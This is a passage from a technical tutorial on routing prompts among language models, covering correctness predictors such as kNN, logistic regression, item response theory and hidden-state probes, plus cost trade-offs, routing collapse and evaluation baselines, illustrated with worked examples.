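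With 20 prompts per cluster, each error rate has a standard error of up to 0.11, so D's lead of 0.15 in coding is only about one standard error of the difference. If two models have true success rates of 70% and 60% in a cluster, the worse model will score higher roughly a quarter of the time when each is tested on 20 prompts. Reducing the maximum standard error to 0.05 would require 100 prompts per cluster, or 1,000 in total. Real clusters also vary in size, and estimates for small ones are even less certain.

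Using fewer clusters gives each one more labels but makes the prompts within it less alike. With a single cluster, the router sends every prompt to the same model. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, if the true error rates of the clusters are known, the accuracy lost by using clusters depends on how far a model's chance of error on a single prompt can differ from its average error rate on that prompt's cluster. A small labelled set adds sampling error.

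They chose the number of clusters, $K$, by testing different values on the older models, which had about six times as many labelled prompts as the new ones. A builder with only 200 labels would probably need fewer clusters than this procedure suggests. The builder could also move each cluster's error rate part of the way towards the model's overall rate, and further when the cluster has few labels.

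Jitkrittum and colleagues also tried a version that learns from the older models' labels how to divide a prompt among several clusters. If a prompt is 70% in a cluster where D's error rate is 0.20 and 30% in one where it is 0.50, D's estimated error rate on that prompt is 0.29.

### How many prompts a new model needs

To test UniRoute, Jitkrittum and colleagues left a random third of EmbedLLM's 112 models out of the router's training, then added them using their labels on a tenth of the prompts. That is about 3,600 prompts per model if they used the whole dataset. The clustering router performed almost as well as one trained on every model's labels. It also did better than kNN, which could draw neighbours only from the labelled tenth.

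*100 instances is all you need* tests the new model on only about 100 prompts and relies more on older models' results. A general predictor uses the new model's results on this reference set and the features of another prompt to predict whether the model will succeed on that prompt. It is trained on the older models' full records, which show how results on the reference set relate to success elsewhere. On familiar kinds of prompts, it did about as well as predictors trained on the new model's full results, but its predictions were worse on unfamiliar kinds.

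When both the prompts and the models are new, there are no older labels to reuse. Liu and colleagues trained on 30 generated prompts from each of 447 task types, or 13,410 in all, but found that five or fewer per type worked nearly as well. Five per type is about 2,200 prompts, which every model in the pool still has to answer.

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that one method needs less evaluation than another for the same accuracy. A few hundred prompts are enough to measure a new model's overall accuracy to within a few points and to notice large strengths or weaknesses. Detecting a ten-point difference within one kind of task takes hundreds of prompts of that kind, unless the older models' records can supply the missing information. If the labelled set comes from a standard benchmark, the new model's developer may already have published its results, and then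 the builder only has to check that the settings match.

### Which models are worth labelling

Many models are too similar to be worth labelling in full. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata measure the diversity of a pool by comparing the columns of its matrix. The distance between two models is one minus the cosine similarity of their columns. For labels of 0 and 1, this is

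$$d=1-\frac{\text{prompts both got right}}{\sqrt{\text{prompts A got right}\times\text{prompts B got right}}}.$$

They then group models that lie within a distance $h$ of each other and calculate the entropy of the groups, $H(h)=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of models in group $i$. As $h$ increases, the groups merge and the entropy falls to zero. They measure the pool's diversity by the area under the curve of $H(h)$ and call this measure hierarchic social entropy.

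In the ten-prompt example from the start, A and B are 0.383 apart, B and C 0.293, and A and C 0.564. Below $h=0.293$ there are three groups, with an entropy of 1.585. Between 0.293 and 0.383, B and C form one group and the entropy is 0.918. Above that, all three models are together. The diversity is

$$0.293\times1.585+0.090\times0.918\approx0.547.$$

By this measure, fewer than ten models capture most of the diversity in EmbedLLM's pool of 112, and four do so in RouterBench's pool of 11. Pools of ordinary models were also much less diverse than same-size pools that Huot and colleagues assembled from purpose-designed specialists.

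However, a distinct model isn't necessarily useful. Removing C lowers the diversity of the ten-prompt pool to 0.383, even though C solves no prompt that A and B both miss. Chance differences also count as diversity. Two identical models that each have a 50% chance of solving each prompt would be about 0.5 apart if their responses were independent.

A better reason to label a model is that it reliably solves prompts the rest of the pool fails, or solves the same prompts for less money. The builder can check this on a small sample first. Running all 112 EmbedLLM models on 300 prompts, and only the ten most useful on the rest, would take about 390,000 responses instead of four million. The sample should match the expected mix of requests. A random 300 prompts from Nine-by-30k would include about one coding prompt, so an excellent coding model could look redundant. If a model's advantage rests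 on a few successes, the builder should collect repeated responses.

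## Training a predictor of success

Training a correctness predictor requires the correctness matrix and a way to turn each prompt into numbers. Methods differ in how they represent the prompt and in whether they use other models' labels to estimate one model's correctness.

Researchers often compare predictors by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For one model, this is the chance that the predictor gives a higher estimate to a random prompt the model got right than to a random prompt it got wrong. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of one model's estimates, so adding 0.3 to all of them wouldn't change it, but that error can make a router send every prompt to the wrong model.

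### Averaging the labels of similar prompts

kNN has no training stage. The builder computes an embedding for every training prompt and stores it with that prompt's labels. For a new prompt $x$, the router computes an embedding with the same encoder and finds the $k$ stored prompts with the most similar embeddings, usually by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors. With $N_k(x)$ as the set of these neighbours, the estimate for model $m$ is its average label on them:

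$$\hat p_m(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in N_k(x)}Y_{i,m}.$$

Here is the calculation for two models and five neighbours, listed from the closest to the farthest.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

The router picks B. With five neighbours, every estimate is a multiple of 0.2, and one more failure by B would have produced a tie. A larger $k$ gives steadier estimates but includes less similar prompts, so builders try several values on validation prompts. They can also give closer neighbours more weight. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the estimates become 11/15 (0.73) for A and 13/15 (0.87) for B.

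At run time, kNN needs one embedding and one search. Its storage grows with the training set. For the 302,371 training prompts in Nine-by-300k, embeddings of 768 numbers each take up about 0.9 gigabytes. But the router can use new labels as soon as the builder adds them.

### A classifier for each model

Logistic regression replaces the stored prompts with a formula. Each model $m$ has a list of weights $w_m$, one for each number in the embedding $e(x)$, and a constant $b_m$:

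$$\hat p_m(x)=\sigma\big(w_m^\top e(x)+b_m\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy over the training prompts, plus a penalty on large weights that discourages memorising:

$$-\sum_i\Big[Y_{i,m}\log\hat p_m(x_i)+(1-Y_{i,m})\log\big(1-\hat p_m(x_i)\big)\Big]+\alpha\lVert w_m\rVert^2.$$

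Suppose an embedding has two numbers, 0.8 and −0.3, the weights are 2 and 1, and the constant is −0.5. The weighted sum plus the constant is 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.69. If the model's label is 0, a training step changes each weight by the step size times the error (0 − 0.69) times the matching number in the embedding. If we ignore the penalty, a step size of 0.5 changes the weights to 1.72 and 1.10 and the constant to −0.84, and the estimate for this prompt falls to 0.55. Training repeats these steps over all the prompts until the loss stops improving.

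Logistic regression adds up a separate contribution from each number. A small neural network can also learn combinations, for example that a model handles long prompts and Hindi but fails on long prompts in Hindi. The builder can train one network per model, or one network with shared layers and a separate output for each model.

In *LLM Router*, Varshney and colleagues compared a shared network with separate networks on the same text embeddings. In the mixed pool, their mean AUCs were 0.807 and 0.802, respectively. But the router built on the shared network beat the best single model by 1.1 points, while the one built on separate networks fell 5.9 points short of it. The separate networks also had a much worse Brier score, the average squared difference between estimate and label (0.216 against 0.135). Since the AUCs were so close, the separate networks probably did worse because their estimates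 were too high or too low, which makes them unreliable for comparing models.

Platt scaling is a common correction for this. It takes a predictor's raw output $z$ for one model and fits $\sigma(cz+d)$ to that model's labels on prompts held back from training. It fits only two numbers per model, so it doesn't need many prompts. Varshney and colleagues tried it, among other corrections, on their text-based predictors. Builders should check the corrected estimates rather than assume that the correction worked.

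### One winner per prompt is a worse label

A builder could instead train a single classifier to name the best model for each prompt. Ties add noise, and they can also split the wins between similar models.

Suppose A, C and D are right on the same 60 of 100 prompts, and B is right on the other 40. If the builder breaks ties at random, A, C and D each win about 20 prompts and B wins 40. A classifier that can't tell these prompts apart learns those shares and sends every prompt to B, which scores 40%. Predictors trained on a separate label for each model estimate a 60% chance of success for A, C and D and 40% for B, so the router picks one of those three and scores 60%.

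A fixed rule, such as naming the cheapest model that was right, prevents the split. However, it makes the labels depend on current prices and the current pool of models, so a price change means relabelling and retraining. Prompts that every model failed have no winner under any rule, so the classifier can't learn from them. The routers in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* avoid these problems by estimating each candidate's probability of being correct.

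### Abilities, difficulties and latent factors

Separate classifiers make no use of the fact that models tend to fail on the same prompts. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, does. It gives each test-taker an ability $\theta_m$ and each question a difficulty $b_i$ and a discrimination $a_i$, which controls how sharply success rises with ability:

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m-b_i)\big).$$

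With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding on a prompt of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

A single ability number is no help to a router that cares only about accuracy. As long as the discriminations are positive, the model with the highest ability has the highest estimate on every prompt, so the router always picks it. To capture different strengths, each model needs several abilities. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *IRT-Router*, use

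$$\hat p_m(x)=\sigma\big(a(x)^\top\theta_m-b(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ and $\theta_m$ are now lists of the same length. A new prompt has no labels from which to fit its difficulty, so they compute $a(x)$ and $b(x)$ by multiplying the prompt's embedding by learned weights. They compute $\theta_m$ in the same way from the embedding of a short written profile of the model, which covers its developer, release date and main features. Training adjusts all these weights together to minimise the cross-entropy over every model and prompt.

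Suppose model A has abilities (2, 0) and model B has (0, 2). On a prompt with discriminations (1, 0.2) and difficulty 1, their estimated chances of success are 73% and 35%. If the discriminations are (0.2, 1) instead, the estimates swap. Raising the difficulty of the first prompt to 3 lowers the estimates to 27% for A and 7% for B, so A still leads, but by 20 points instead of 38. Difficulty therefore matters mainly when the router also considers price, because the smaller lead may not justify paying more for A.

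Song and colleagues present the abilities as a way to explain the router's choices. These explanations need some caution because the formula doesn't force the discriminations to be positive, so a higher "ability" can lower an estimate. Their second version names the abilities in advance. A language model reads five sample prompts from each cluster of similar prompts and lists the abilities they require. A small neural network then combines this list with the abilities and difficulties. The explanations are easier to read but depend on the list being correct.

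In EmbedLLM, Zhuang and colleagues do without profiles and learn a list of numbers $v_m$ for each model directly from its labels. This is a latent-factor model, also known as matrix factorisation. The factors are latent because nobody decides beforehand what they stand for. The method compresses the prompt's embedding into a list $u(x)$ of the same length $d$, multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results with learned weights $c_j$:

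$$\hat p_m(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}c_j\,v_{m,j}\,u_j(x)+c_0\Big).$$

A latent-factor model amounts to a separate logistic regression for each language model, with every language model's weights being a mixture of the same $d$ patterns. For EmbedLLM's 112 language models and embeddings of 768 numbers, fitting the regressions independently would require about 86,000 weights. A latent-factor model with $d=20$ would require about 17,600, which leaves more labels for estimating each one.

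Zhuang and colleagues compared it with kNN by the share of test labels that each predicted correctly.

| Training prompts | kNN | Latent factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.7% | 64.4% |
| 5,000 | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| about 29,000 | 71.5% | 74.1% |

The last 24,000 prompts added less than a point to either method's score. The latent-factor router handled 3,000 prompts in 3.8 seconds on one GPU. However, it scored only about as well as picking the best model for each source benchmark, which suggests it mostly learned which models suit which benchmarks.

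Item-response models have done less well elsewhere. In Varshney and colleagues' search over text-based methods, an item-response model had the lowest mean AUC in the frontier pool (0.756), although it also used a different text encoder from the leading methods.

### Fine-tuning a text encoder

Unlike the methods so far, fine-tuning also trains the encoder. The builder takes a pretrained encoder such as BERT or DeBERTa, attaches one output per model and feeds it the training prompts as text. The loss is the cross-entropy summed over all the models' labels, and each training step adjusts the weights of both the encoder and the outputs. This could make the encoder sensitive to details that barely affect a prompt's meaning but do affect success, such as the number of steps in a calculation. At run time, a single pass through the encoder produces every estimate, so it takes about as much compute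 as embedding the prompt with an encoder of the same size.

Encoders have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, which is a drawback because most correctness matrices have only thousands of prompts. Varshney and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on about 11,900 training prompts for their small pool, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The fine-tuned model had a mean AUC of 0.706, the lowest of their experiments on that pool. A network trained on embeddings from an unchanged DeBERTa reached 0.762, the highest of their text-based methods.

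Milios and Pal (2026) found something similar in *Scout Before You Route* when predicting the length of a model's response. A linear predictor on the hidden states of Qwen3-0.6B did better than a fully fine-tuned copy of the same model. With only a few hundred training problems per benchmark, fine-tuning may have damaged the model's existing useful features. Neither study tested a matrix as large as Nine-by-300k, where fine-tuning would have a better chance of beating a linear predictor.

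### The argument for kNN

Li (2025), in *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing*, argues that elaborate predictors are rarely worth the added complexity. Li gave the same BERT embeddings to a range of methods and used each to predict both score and cost. The table gives the area under the curve of score against cost, averaged over ten pools of models, on a scale up to 100. This measure differs from the AUC used elsewhere in this section. Random choice averaged 40.4 and the oracle 64.9.

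| Method | Average area | Time to route RouterBench |
|---|---|---|
| kNN, $k=10$ | 49.2 | 76 seconds |
| kNN, $k=100$ | 52.7 | 66 seconds |
| Linear regression | 53.1 | 85 seconds |
| Latent factors, linear | 52.7 | 96 seconds |
| Neural network | 51.7 | 116 seconds |
| Graph network, $k=100$ | 51.8 | 872 seconds |
| Attention network, $k=100$ | 50.2 | 883 seconds |

kNN with 100 neighbours beat the neural, graph and attention networks, but linear regression did slightly better still. The small differences in time mean little, since kNN took longer with 10 neighbours than with 100. The graph and attention networks were more than ten times slower than kNN even though they ran on GPUs and kNN didn't.

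When Li trained on one RouterBench dataset and tested on the others, kNN lost 2.6 points, linear regression 3.3 and the linear latent-factor model 6.7. kNN and linear regression then scored almost the same, at 73.9 and 73.7.

Li attributes kNN's success to locality, meaning that a model performs similarly on prompts whose embeddings are close. Li proves that if this holds within a distance $\delta$, the number of training prompts kNN needs grows in proportion to $1/\delta^d$. Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. Li estimates that $d$ is between 2 and 28 for RouterBench. With $\delta=0.1$, $1/\delta^d$ is 100 when $d=2$ and $10^{28}$ when $d=28$, so the theorem can explain kNN's success only on datasets where $d$ is near the bottom of that range.

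Li also measured locality directly and found that the models' scores on two prompts agreed less the farther apart the prompts were. The correlation between distance and agreement was −0.82 on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and −0.88 on GSM8K. Li sorted the pairs into bins by distance to show this, which averages out much of the variation between individual pairs, so the strong trend doesn't mean that any single neighbour is a reliable guide.

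These measurements suggest a check for a working router. Its estimate deserves less trust if the $k$-th neighbour of the new prompt is unusually far away or if the neighbours' labels disagree. Li accepts that more complex methods may be justified for rare prompts with few close neighbours and for tasks that combine several domains.

The main reply to Li is that every text method received the same embeddings. The comparison therefore shows that a more complicated formula extracts little more from them, but not that they contain everything a predictor could use. An easy and a hard problem on the same topic can have almost the same embedding. Lu, Zhang and colleagues found that both kNN and trained routers tend to learn which models are strong overall rather than how they differ on a particular prompt. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* describes their comparison as covering 21 methods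 on five benchmarks.

### Reading a model's hidden states

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state for every token. In most models, a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token's state is the one that can reflect the whole prompt. A predictor can use this state, $h$, in place of a text embedding:

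$$\hat p_m(x)=\sigma\big(w_m^\top h(x)+b_m\big).$$

A linear probe is a logistic regression on a model's hidden states. The builder runs the training prompts through the model, saves the hidden states and fits the probe's weights to the labels. The model doesn't change. Different layers carry different information, so the builder must also choose a layer, usually by trying several on validation prompts.

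The probe can read the internal states of either the candidate or another model. The candidate's states may show whether it recognises the facts in a question, which can't be determined from the text alone. But using them requires access to the candidate's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and every candidate has to process every prompt before the router can choose.

A single separate model can predict success for all of the candidates. It reads the prompt once, and a different set of weights for each candidate turns its internal states into an estimate of that candidate's success. This works for closed models too, because only labels are needed from the candidates. The separate model's states don't give direct information about a candidate's abilities, so the predictor has to learn each candidate's weaknesses from its past results.

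### A direction from wrong to right

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, read six open models' own states with a very simple kind of probe. They averaged the states for the questions a model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the averages, $w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$, gives a direction from wrong to right, and the score of a new question is its position along that direction:

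$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \mu=\tfrac12(\mu_{\text{true}}+\mu_{\text{false}}).$$

If the average state is (4, 3) for questions the model answers right and (1, −1) for those it answers wrong, then the difference is $w=(3,4)$ and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A question with the state (4, 2) scores 1.7, its distance from the midpoint along $w$, which puts it on the right-answer side. The score isn't a probability, so a router would need to convert it to one, for example with Platt scaling, before comparing models.

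They trained the probe on trivia questions from TriviaQA and compared it with a logistic regression on OpenAI text embeddings. The table gives the AUC for two of the six models.

| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
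| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic medals | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The text classifier was better for five of the six models on TriviaQA itself, but the probe was better for all six on questions about birth years and cities. This suggests that the probe had learned something more general than the topics of the training questions. It worked well with 160 training examples, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full set of 48,540.

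The probe trained on trivia failed on GSM8K, where its AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models. The text classifier did slightly better for four of them, but its AUC never exceeded 0.60 either. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well there, so the states contained a signal about success in mathematics, but the direction learned from trivia did not capture it. Predicting success in mathematics therefore requires training on labels from mathematics questions.

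### Probes on candidates that reason

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* fitted a separate linear probe to each candidate model's own internal states for mathematics and coding problems. They used cross-entropy for yes-or-no labels and squared error for success rates measured over repeated responses. They collected 50 responses per prompt from the smaller models and five from GPT-OSS-20B. They chose the layer, token position and penalty size on validation data, and applied Platt scaling to the yes-or-no probes.

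When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always wrote its most likely next token, the probe had an AUC of 0.84 on mathematics. A classifier based on the words in the prompt scored 0.64, and one based on the prompt's length scored 0.61.

The probe did worse as GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort increased. Here a label of 1 means the most common answer among five responses was correct.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | Linear probe AUC | Neural probe AUC |
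|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 |

These AUCs are averages over three benchmarks. One of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 test problems, and the model failed only two at high effort, so the averages are imprecise. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found the same decline on 2,975 problems from school mathematics competitions. The rank correlation between estimated and measured success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort for the linear probe, and from 0.44 to 0.11 for the neural probe. A likely reason is that, at high effort, more of the outcome depends on reasoning the model does after the probe reads the prompt.

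They also built a router that chose among two 7B models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three effort levels. On the MATH benchmark, the router was as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B at high effort (92%) and cost about 70% less. On AIME 2025, it matched that model's 93.3% accuracy and cost $1.15 instead of $1.75.

On GSM8K, it chose Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. Using the smaller model for every prompt would achieve this large saving without a probe, so a saving relative to the most expensive model is weak evidence that a predictor can tell prompts apart.

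### One model that stands in for all the candidates

Varshney and colleagues used a stand-in model, which they call the encoder, with a network called SharedTrunkNet. The procedure has five steps:

1. The encoder reads each training prompt, and the builder saves the hidden states from the upper half of its layers.
2. For each candidate, the builder picks a layer that separates the prompts the candidate got right from those it got wrong. The measure is the squared distance between the two groups' average states, divided by the total spread within the groups.
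3. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the states vary most, reduces each candidate's states to between 50 and 300 numbers.
4. The builder joins these lists into one long input for a neural network with shared layers and one output per candidate, and trains it with cross-entropy.
5. The builder trains ten copies from different random starting points and averages the estimates of the five that do best on validation data.

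The best encoders' states predicted the candidates' success better than the candidates' own states did. In the mixed pool, linear probes predicted GPT-OSS-120B's success with an AUC of 0.80 from its own states and 0.86 from Qwen3.5-122B's. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the two models are about the same size and probes on the states of the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B also reached 0.86.

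The next table compares SharedTrunkNet with three predictors that use text embeddings. Each cell gives the mean AUC, followed by the router's gain or loss in accuracy relative to the best single model.

| Predictor | Frontier pool | Small pool | Mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | 0.789, +5.8 points | 0.733, +2.5 points | 0.773, −1.9 points |
| Latent factors | 0.794, +5.1 points | 0.749, −4.4 points | 0.782, −4.5 points |
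| Shared network on text | 0.804, +8.3 points | 0.760, +2.7 points | 0.807, +1.1 points |
| SharedTrunkNet | 0.856, +10.9 points | 0.826, +4.2 points | 0.882, +1.2 points |

SharedTrunkNet led in every pool, but in the mixed pool, where its AUC was much higher than the shared text network's, it improved the router by only 0.1 points. A predictor can achieve a high AUC just by recognising which prompts are hard for every model, which doesn't help it choose between models. Mixing benchmarks raises AUC further, because a predictor gains from learning that Humanity's Last Exam questions are harder than MMLU-Pro questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues calculated AUC within each mathematics benchmark before averaging, so their lower AUCs don't show that their probes were worse.

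SharedTrunkNet is weak on unfamiliar material. When Varshney and colleagues removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data, accuracy on its questions fell from 44.3% to 32.9%, with a mean AUC of only 0.64. A graph-based router that used text embeddings also scored 32.9%.

In a milder test, they trained on science and technology questions from MMLU-Pro and tested on humanities and social sciences. SharedTrunkNet lost 0.74 points compared with training on the full mixture. Their results show smaller losses for separate text networks (0.40 points) and kNN (0.43), although they call SharedTrunkNet's loss the smallest of any router.

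The encoder in these tests was often far larger than an ordinary text encoder, which could account for part of its advantage. Milios and Pal compared two models of the same size and family, and hidden states from Qwen3-4B predicted success better than embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-4B on every dataset they compared. Torti and colleagues found that kNN improved on unfamiliar task families when they replaced text embeddings with hidden states from a model of similar size.

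Milios and Pal also found that the elaborate network was mostly unnecessary. With a few hundred training problems per benchmark, one logistic regression per candidate tied their reimplementation of Varshney and colleagues' method on four of five datasets. It did worse only on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where neither method predicted success well. So Li's preference for simple formulas is compatible with the case for richer inputs.

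### Which method to use

The choice depends on how many labels the builder has, which models' internals are accessible, and how long users can wait.

| Method | When it makes sense | Work for each new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| kNN | the labels change often | one embedding and a search |
| Logistic regression | there are hundreds or thousands of labels per model | one embedding and a weighted sum per model |
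| Latent factors | many models share the same training prompts | one embedding and a short calculation per model |
| Fine-tuned encoder | the matrix is very large | one pass through the encoder |
| Probes on the candidates | all the candidates are open and the pool is small | every candidate reads the prompt |
| Probes on a stand-in | some candidates are closed, or the pool is large | one model reads the prompt |

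A stand-in takes longer to run than a small text encoder, but the delay is short compared with the time a large model needs to write an answer. The 4B model that Milios and Pal used took 19 to 28 milliseconds per prompt on an H100 GPU. In Varshney and colleagues' pool of frontier models, reading the prompt with a stand-in added less than 1% to both the cost and the total response time. The overhead matters more when the candidates are small and fast.

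A good first experiment is to run kNN and logistic regression on the same text embeddings, since both take little time to set up. The builder can then replace the embeddings with the hidden states of a small open model and repeat the test with the same training and validation prompts. If the AUC rises but the router doesn't choose better models, the hidden states probably add information only about which prompts are hard.

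## Choosing a model from the predictions and testing the result

If only accuracy matters, a router picks the model with the highest estimated chance of success. If price matters too, it needs a rule for trading accuracy against price. In both cases, the builder needs to test whether the router's choices beat using one model for every prompt.

### Success minus cost

The usual rule picks the model with the highest value of

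$$\hat p_m(x)-\lambda\,c_m(x),$$

where $\hat p_m(x)$ is the estimated success probability of model $m$ on prompt $x$, $c_m(x)$ is the expected cost of the call in dollars, and $\lambda$ is the amount of success probability the user would give up to save a dollar.

Suppose model A has an estimate of 0.80 and costs 2 cents per call, while model B has an estimate of 0.74 and costs 0.2 cents. The two models tie when

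$$\lambda=\frac{0.80-0.74}{0.02-0.002}\approx 3.3\text{ per dollar}.$$

The router picks A when $\lambda$ is below that value and B when it is above. Sending 100 such prompts to A instead of B costs 1.80 dollars more and gives six more correct answers, so each extra correct answer costs 30 cents. The best $\lambda$ is therefore one divided by the value of a correct answer in dollars. Someone who values a correct answer at a dollar should set $\lambda=1$ and get A, while someone who values it at 10 cents should set $\lambda=10$ and get B. A builder with a fixed budget can instead try several values of $\lambda$ on validation prompts and keep the smallest one that fits the budget.

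Small errors in the estimates can move the switching point a long way. If B's true success probability is 0.77, the models should tie at $\lambda = 1.7$ instead of 3.3. For any $\lambda$ in between, the router chooses A when B is better value, even though it ranks their accuracy correctly.

The cost is also an estimate, because nobody knows the length of a response in advance. A simple estimate is the model's average cost on similar training prompts. The builder should test the rule with the recorded cost of each response, however, because an average doesn't show which prompts led the model to write ten times as much as usual.

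Values of $\lambda$ from different papers may not be comparable. Lu, Zhang and colleagues maximise $(1-\lambda)\hat p-\lambda\tilde c$, where $\tilde c$ is the model's cost divided by that of the most expensive candidate on the same prompt. On this scale, A costs 1 and B costs 0.1, so they tie at $\lambda=0.0625$. The smallest nonzero $\lambda$ in the paper is 0.2, at which B scores higher.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

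When a router picks the model with the highest estimated success rate, that estimate tends to be too high, because the highest of several noisy estimates is biased upward. The same bias inflates an estimated one-model ceiling. Suppose ten models all succeed on 60% of a certain kind of prompt, and the router estimates each model's rate from 25 independent labels. Each estimate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the highest of the ten averages about 75%, even though the chosen model still succeeds only 60% of the time.

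More labels reduce the error and more models increase it. The top estimate averages about 0.68 with 100 labels per model, and about 0.83 with 100 models and 25 labels each. The error is smaller for a kNN predictor because all the models' labels come from the same neighbours. If those neighbours are easy, all the estimates rise together, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The overestimate doesn't reduce accuracy when the models are equally good, but it does when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose an eleventh model succeeds 65% of the time and has so many labels that its estimate is almost exactly 0.65. At least one of the other ten will have an estimate above 0.65 by chance about 96% of the time, so the router will nearly always pick a worse model.

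The remedy that helps with UniRoute's small clusters also works here: move each estimate towards the model's overall success rate. If the builder gives the overall rate of 0.60 the weight of 75 labels, an estimate of 0.75 from 25 labels becomes

$$\frac{25\times0.75+75\times0.60}{100}\approx0.64,$$

and the eleventh model wins. The penalty on large weights in logistic regression has a similar effect. The right amount of adjustment depends on how much the models' strengths really vary between kinds of prompts, so the builder should choose it on validation data.

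### Routers that collapse onto one model

Many trained routers end up sending most prompts to the same model. Lai and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, call this routing collapse. They define it as the router increasingly defaulting to the strongest and most expensive model as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do.

The cost rule can choose an expensive model even when a cheap one would do almost as well. Suppose a strong model and a cheap one both nearly always solve a prompt, with estimated chances of success of 0.981 and 0.980. With a large budget, $\lambda$ is close to zero, so the rule can choose the strong model for a difference of 0.001, even if it costs ten times as much.

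Lai and Ye blame a mismatch between how the predictor is trained and how the router uses its estimates. Training aims to bring the estimates close to the labels, but the router's choice depends only on their order. Suppose two models' true success probabilities are 0.69 and 0.71. Estimates of 0.71 and 0.69 are each off by only 0.02 but rank the wrong model first, while estimates of 0.55 and 0.60 are off by 0.14 and 0.11 but rank the right one first. Their router, EquiRouter, therefore learns to rank the models, and the budget only determines which models it can choose from.

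*Breaking the Tie* (2026) attributes collapse to noisy labels instead. Its router learns from success rates averaged over clusters of similar prompts, so that one lucky or unlucky response matters less. Noise makes small differences between models hard to learn from a few thousand prompts, but random noise alone shouldn't cause collapse with plenty of data, because cross-entropy training recovers the average success rate. The method resembles kNN, which also averages over similar prompts.

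Collapse can also be the right response when the predictor has little information. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of prompts and a cheap one on 70%. The predictor detects only small differences between prompts, so its estimates range from 76% to 84% for the strong model and from 66% to 74% for the cheap one. The strong model therefore has the higher estimate on every prompt. If accuracy is all that matters, sending every prompt to the strong model is the best use of these estimates, even if the cheap model is the only one to solve 8% of the prompts.

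A router can also end up choosing the cheapest model for almost every prompt. Garg and Sagtani trained routers to predict the right Gemma model for each prompt in a set of general instructions. The smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of the test prompts. All three versions of the router chose it almost every time and scored 79.3%, and removing input features made practically no difference. Always choosing the smallest model, regardless of the prompt, would give the same accuracy. Reporting how often a router picks each model exposes this problem even when the accuracy looks respectable.

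### Separate data and simple baselines

A sound test on familiar kinds of prompts uses different data for each decision. Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues split their prompts into about 50% for training, 15% for validation, 15% for calibration and 20% for testing. The training set is for fitting the predictor and identifying the best single model. Steps such as clustering or principal component analysis should also be fitted only on this set, so that they don't use information from the test prompts. The validation set is for choosing between encoders, methods and settings, the calibration set is for fitting corrections such as Platt scaling, and the test set is only for the final comparison.

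Using the test prompts to choose settings overstates the result, though sometimes only slightly. Li and colleagues split their data 70/30 and describe no validation set. Avengers-Pro, a clustering router, has 101 settings for trading accuracy against cost, and they report the one with the highest test accuracy, 68.58%. Nearby settings scored almost the same, so the choice made little difference here. Choosing among very different methods on a few hundred test prompts would be riskier.

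Three baselines are worth reporting:

- the best single model, chosen on the training prompts
- the best model for each task family, also chosen on the training prompts
- a random router that picks each model as often as the tested router does, but ignores the prompt

Comparing the tested router with the random router shows how much the tested router gains from reading the prompts. In the ten-prompt example from the start, the router sent seven prompts to A and three to B. Choosing at random which seven go to A would give an average score of $0.7\times70\%+0.3\times60\%=67\%$. The router scored 80%, so matching models to prompts added 13 points. Its score was 10 points higher than that of A, the best single model.

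### Calibration and ranking

Accuracy shows how good the router's choices were, but not what went wrong when they were bad. Two further measures help with that.

The builder should first check calibration on the estimates for the models the router chooses. A predictor can look well calibrated when each model is checked separately and still overestimate how often the chosen models will be right. If the estimates for the chosen models average 75% and those models are right 68% of the time, the estimates are seven percentage points too high on average.

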